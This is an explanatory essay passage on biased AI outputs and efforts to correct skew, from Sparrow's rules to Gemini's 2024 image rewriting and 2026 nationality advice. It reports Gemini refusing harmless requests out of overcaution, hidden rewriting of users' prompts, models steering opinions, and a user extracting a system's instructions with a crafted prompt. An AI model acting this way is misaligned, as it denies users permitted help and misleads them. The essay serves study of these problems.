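The experiments show that slanted output can influence people within a session. Any effect on the beliefs of whole societies is an inference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model with many users could sway a population's position on a policy, but the autocomplete study did not observe this.

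Individual shifts add up only if they point in the same direction, and some evidence suggests that they do. Röttger and colleagues found no measure on which two of their three models produced significant distortions in opposite directions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts based on human writing, and gives an example in which a model systematically moved the posts toward supporting a proposal. LinkedIn already offers a similar feature. Cultural differences can shrink in the same way. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites a study in which Indian writers who used AI suggestions described their own festivals and foods in more generic or exoticized terms.

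It is much less clear whether the shifts last. *When Stereotypes GTG* also cites research in which examples that contradicted stereotypes briefly reduced implicit bias, but lasting change proved difficult. The influence of biased AI might fade just as quickly, and outside the laboratory people also hear from friends, colleagues and news media. But people may use the same assistant every day, and the participants who judged faces became more biased the longer they worked with the classifier. A 25-minute session or a three-day follow-up cannot show which of these effects would be stronger over several years.

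## What happens when developers try to correct the skew

Developers can block a slur by checking each answer before the user sees it. The same kind of check can't correct a skew, because a story about a male doctor passes whether the model writes about male doctors half the time or every time.

Suppose P(y) is the share of a model's answers that are of kind y, and a filter lets through a fraction a(y) of them. Among the answers that users see, the share is

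Q(y) = P(y)a(y) / Σ P(z)a(z)

where the sum covers every kind of answer z. If stories about male and female doctors pass the filter equally often, a(y) cancels out and a 90/10 split stays at 90/10.

Training on ratings of single answers has a similar limitation. The average reward is Σ Q(y)r(y), where Q(y) is the share of answers of kind y and r(y) is the reward for each. If raters like stories about men and stories about women equally, and each story earns a reward of 1, the average is 1 whether the model splits them evenly, splits them 90/10 or writes only about men. The ratings therefore don't favor one mix over another.

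### Sparrow's rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* describes an early example, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, including one against stereotypes and other harmful generalizations about groups. People tried to trick the chatbot into breaking one rule at a time and recorded whether it did. The researchers trained one reward model on these judgments and another on people's preferences between answers, then used both to train Sparrow by reinforcement learning. After this training, Sparrow broke the rules in 8% of such attempts.

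They then tested it on questions that had one answer fitting a stereotype and one going against it. Their bias score was

s = (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / (total of both)

A score of 0 means an even balance, and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. On Winogender, which tests how a model matches pronouns to people in different occupations, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On BBQ questions that did not contain enough information to answer, so that "I don't know" was correct, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories.

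On the BBQ questions, the score also depends on how often the model guesses, because the researchers multiplied s by the share of questions it wrongly answered. If a model guesses on 25% of the questions and 60% of its guesses fit the stereotype, s is 0.2 and the score is 0.05. If it guesses on 50% with the same 60/40 split, the score doubles to 0.10. The researchers found that much of the increase came from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often. People may have preferred chatbots that gave an answer, so the rules may have had no part in the increase, but they did not prevent it.

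The example of how often Sparrow mentions women when users ask about notable scientists was only an illustration, and none of these tests measured it. OpenAI's tests with users' names showed that reinforcement learning does not always increase bias.

### Filters that remove people along with insults

A filter can make a skew worse if it blocks harmless text about some groups more often than harmless text about others. The Sparrow paper cites two 2021 studies, one led by Johannes Welbl and the other by Albert Xu, on methods for making language models less toxic. Both found that these methods made models worse at handling text about minority groups or in dialects such as African American English. Software that detects toxic language learns partly from insults aimed at minorities, so it can flag text just because it mentions a minority group.

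In a hypothetical example, a group appears in 10% of documents, and a filter removes 30% of those documents but only 5% of the others. The group's share falls to 7.6%. Someone who read the remaining documents would find fewer insults but could not tell that harmless pages had also disappeared.

### Rebalancing the training data

Developers can change the data by giving some examples more weight in training. Each group's weight is its target share divided by its actual share. If women make up 25% of the engineers in a collection of pictures and the target is 50%, each picture of a woman gets a weight of 2 and each picture of a man gets 2/3.

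In 2022, OpenAI reweighted the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2 to correct a skew that its own filter had added. The filter had removed sexual and violent pictures, which took out proportionally more pictures of women than of men. OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had made scarcer, and this brought the proportions back close to the original ones. Undoing the filter's skew is a more modest goal than correcting the skew of the web.

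Balancing a whole collection may not balance the answers to ordinary requests. In the earlier example of 100 pictures of mechanics, the captions left gender unstated for about 6 of the 20 pictures of women and 56 of the 80 pictures of men. If a developer weighted the pictures so that women made up half of the full set, women would still make up only about 31% of those with gender-neutral captions, which are most like a request for "a mechanic". The developer would have to balance those pictures separately, and do the same for every occupation.

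When a small group is given more weight, the model learns what the group looks like from a few heavily repeated examples. If the group appears in 1% of the pictures and the target is 25%, each of its pictures needs a weight of 25. The developer also needs reliable labels, which are hard to get for race.

The retraining experiments by Yahia and colleagues had mixed results, but they are a weak test of this remedy because they changed the sources of the text without deliberately balancing the groups in it.

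### Adding words to the request

Changing a user's request costs much less than retraining the model. In July 2022, OpenAI began inserting words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" into some image requests without showing users, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. OpenAI said it applied the technique to requests that specified no race or gender, such as "firefighter", in an announcement quoted in Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. The company wanted its pictures to reflect the diversity of the world's population. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* describes this kind of rewriting as an attempt to compensate for training data that lacks diversity.

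A service could add "man" or "woman" to each request at random. If the pictures always match the added word, half will show women, however skewed the image model is. If the word has no effect on a fifth of requests, and 90% of those pictures show men, then men will appear in 58% of all pictures (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

The wording added to a prompt affects who appears in the pictures. Brookings, a US think tank, gives the example of a system that turns "a group of pedestrians" into "a diverse group of pedestrians", and found signs of such a step in its tests of DALL·E. This may help explain why DALL·E 3 was the only model in the tests by Klassert and colleagues to show a minority of white faces in both languages. But one person can't be diverse. If the image model treats "a diverse doctor" as a doctor who is not a white man, no picture will show a white man. Choosing the added description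 at random for each request avoids this, because the people then vary from picture to picture.

Adding instructions is less reliable for text, as Le Jeune and colleagues found when they asked models for diverse and inclusive characters. A story can include someone from every group and still give each a stereotypical job.

### Gemini's historical pictures in February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024 and paused it for pictures of people about three weeks later (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024), and Gemini had apparently refused to show white people.

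Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* explains that Gemini rewrote each request before passing it to the image model, Imagen 2. The AI Incident Database reports that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". That report relies partly on a user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe its own instructions. Maginative reports that the AI expert Peter Gostev found something similar when he used a specially written prompt to reveal the rewritten requests. Google had not confirmed the exact instruction.

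A rule that adds an ethnicity whenever the user hasn't named one would explain the historical pictures. It would treat a request for a German soldier in 1943 the same way as a request for a firefighter, because the user named no ethnicity in either. But a firefighter could be of any ethnicity, while the date and country leave little doubt about what nearly all such soldiers looked like.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests "that should clearly not show a range". He wrote that Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. He defended the original aim, saying that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see people of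 more than one ethnicity.

One picture was enough to expose the mistake, but it takes many to detect the skew that the rewriting was meant to offset. Companies therefore have more incentive to avoid a bad correction, which can embarrass them within days, than to correct a skew that users may never notice.

### "I am alone with an Algerian"

The Gemini controversy of August 2026 was about advice in Google's AI summaries. On August 23, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two Google searches, whose results Saliou (2026) describes in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*. When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the summary suggested enjoying his Italian charm but trusting her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave police numbers in case she felt in danger.

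The newspaper Charente Libre then tried more nationalities in Google's AI Mode, as *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (2026) reports. For a Moroccan, the answer included a helpline for women who have experienced violence. For a Spaniard, it included a Spanish phrase for suggesting a coffee or a beer. For a Nigerian, there was a warning against sharing bank details, although the user had not mentioned money.

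Other answers did not fit a simple divide between Western countries and the rest. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Google's AI called being alone with a Salvadoran an excellent opportunity to learn about another culture, but replied that nationality made no difference when the person was Haitian.

Saliou tested ChatGPT and Claude as well as Google's Gemini and found that all three favored the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones, to different degrees. All three also portrayed Roma people as dangerous. Hajdari notes that ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when the tester asked a direct question.

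Google had already replied to complaints on August 20, three days before the French video, and agreed that the results were "not what they should be". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports that Google also said results varied a lot between searches and that the inconsistent warnings were not unique to any one group. That could be true even if the warnings were much more common for some groups. The news reports give examples rather than rates, and measuring the gap would require repeating each search many times. Still, several people independently found similar differences, so chance alone probably doesn't explain them.

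The answer about the Moroccan might have seemed odd even by itself, because the user had mentioned no danger. But a woman who saw only that answer could have assumed that any woman alone with a man would get the same advice. The simplest paired-request experiment changes one word, and here that made the difference obvious.

By August 26, the same searches were producing generic replies or requests for more context. Islam Channel quotes a new answer that described being alone with a Muslim as "completely normal, safe". The change removed the contrast for this phrase, but it doesn't show whether the models still associate Algerians with danger when a user asks about a neighbor or a tenant. With generic replies, someone who really is afraid may also no longer get an emergency number right away.

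A skew can also come from outside the model. In July, users complained that Google answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" differently from the same question about a Black doctor. Google replied that the response seemed to draw on particular web pages for that search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). If so, retraining the model on balanced data might not have changed the answer.

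### Training toward a chosen mix

Developers can also train a model directly on whatever proportions they want, whereas Verbalized Sampling can at best restore the base model's mix. Jo (2026) tested this kind of training on a small assistant, Llama 3.2 1B, in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*.

For each question x, let P(v | x) be the target share of answer v, and Q(v | x) the probability that the model gives it. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

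L = −Σ P(v | x) ln Q(v | x)

summed over all answers and questions. The logarithm makes the loss large when the model gives a very low probability to an answer, and the factor P(v | x) makes that matter most for answers that should be common.

In one of the survey questions Jo used, 53.8% of people called more spending on education a top priority. Another 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% a lower priority, and 3.9% opposed it. A model that gives the first answer 97% of the time and each of the others 1% has a loss of 2.14, while a model that matches the survey has a loss of 1.03, the lowest possible. The loss on this question equals 1.03 plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's distribution and the model's, which is zero only when they are identical.

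Each training step changes an answer's score in proportion to P − Q, the answer's target share minus its current share of the model's answers. The score falls if the model gives the answer too often, rises if the model gives it too rarely, and stops changing once the shares match. An ordinary reward, by contrast, keeps pushing the model toward the best-rated answer, however common that answer already is.

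Answers longer than one token need an extra step. If "umbrella" consists of the tokens "um" and "brella", its probability is the chance of "um" multiplied by the chance of "brella" after "um". Jo arranged the answers to each question as a branching tree and set a target at every branch. Jo gave the first token 5 to 20 times the weight of later ones, because it determines which answers remain possible.

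On survey questions the model had not seen in training, the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the human answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. This measure depends on both how many answers are wrong and how far they are from the target along the scale. Choosing the best single temperature reduced the distance only to 0.17, because temperature can't change which answer is most common.

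Open questions were harder. Jo used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books. The total variation distance fell from about 0.74 to 0.67 on new questions, so two thirds of the answers would still need to change to match the human ones.

Training also had side effects. After the survey training, the model did worse on a general knowledge test in nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports. After the *Family Feud* training, it did better on that test, but about a third of its short stories broke off early and its jokes lost their punchlines. For example, it asked why the scarecrow won an award but gave no answer. The model probably learned to stop early because *Family Feud* answers are only a few words long. If so, longer training examples might prevent this, but Jo did not test that.

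The experiment used one small model and did not measure the gender or race of the people in its answers, so it is only indirect evidence that the method could correct a social skew. Training on human answers would also copy any skew in them, such as the surplus of male animals in The Pudding's survey. Developers who wanted an even split would have to set that target themselves.

### Overcorrection and erasure

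A correction can overshoot when it applies the same push to every case. Suppose a model's stories start with the same share of women in each occupation as the US workforce, and post-training doubles the odds that any worker is a woman. The share of women would rise from 22% to 36% among surgeons, closer to an even split, but from 87% to 93% among nurses, further from one. Training toward a target for each occupation would avoid this, because the push would shrink as the model neared the target.

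In the hiring experiments, most newer models slightly preferred Black-named and female candidates, which may be a similar overshoot. Females nearly disappeared from the stories about talking animals, possibly as a side effect of neutral wording.

Neutral wording works better for some tasks than others. If a model's advice about being alone with someone stops depending on nationality, no nationality loses anything. A story needs characters, though, and a group can disappear from stories even if every remaining character is inoffensive. A developer who counted only stereotyped answers would see an improvement in both cases.

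### Which mix to aim for

Any remedy that changes who appears needs a target, and people disagree about what it should be when a request leaves identity open.

**Equal shares** don't carry past discrimination forward. A girl who asks for pictures of engineers would see as many women as men, even though employers kept women out of engineering for generations. Equal shares also work for characters with no real population to match, such as talking bears. But the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If there are four racial groups, each gets 25% of the pictures. If the developer splits one of them in two, each of the five groups gets 20%, so the people in the divided group now get 40%.

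**Real-world shares** are more informative. The experiment with Google image searches suggests that the pictures people see shift their ideas about a job, so pictures in which half the nurses were men would give a false idea of who does the work. But the real share may result from exclusion, and pictures that repeat it could help preserve it. Developers also have to choose which population's shares to match. OpenAI's 2022 target was the world population, which Wei and colleagues estimate is about 11% white. With that target, a Norwegian who asked for a picture of a firefighter would rarely see one who looked like most firefighters in Norway.

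Google's explanation in 2024 supports varying the mix of people by context, with a range of people for a dog walker and historical accuracy for a Viking. This avoids the absurd results of applying one rule everywhere, but it relies on the model to detect when identity matters, and the model learned about context from the same skewed data. It might associate "chief executive" with men as readily as it associates "Viking" with Scandinavians. Auditing would also be harder, because a developer could defend almost any skew as a response to context.

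Leaving the choice to **the user** means a company doesn't have to impose its own view of society. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" should get exactly that. But many people won't specify, so they will get the default. The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues usually left the AI's paragraphs unchanged. People who later see a picture or read a story had no say in the request.

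These positions are partly compatible. A model could follow the user's explicit wishes first, then any clear context, and use a default mix only when it has neither. The choice between equal and real-world shares would then affect fewer answers, though it would still affect everyone who types only "a doctor".
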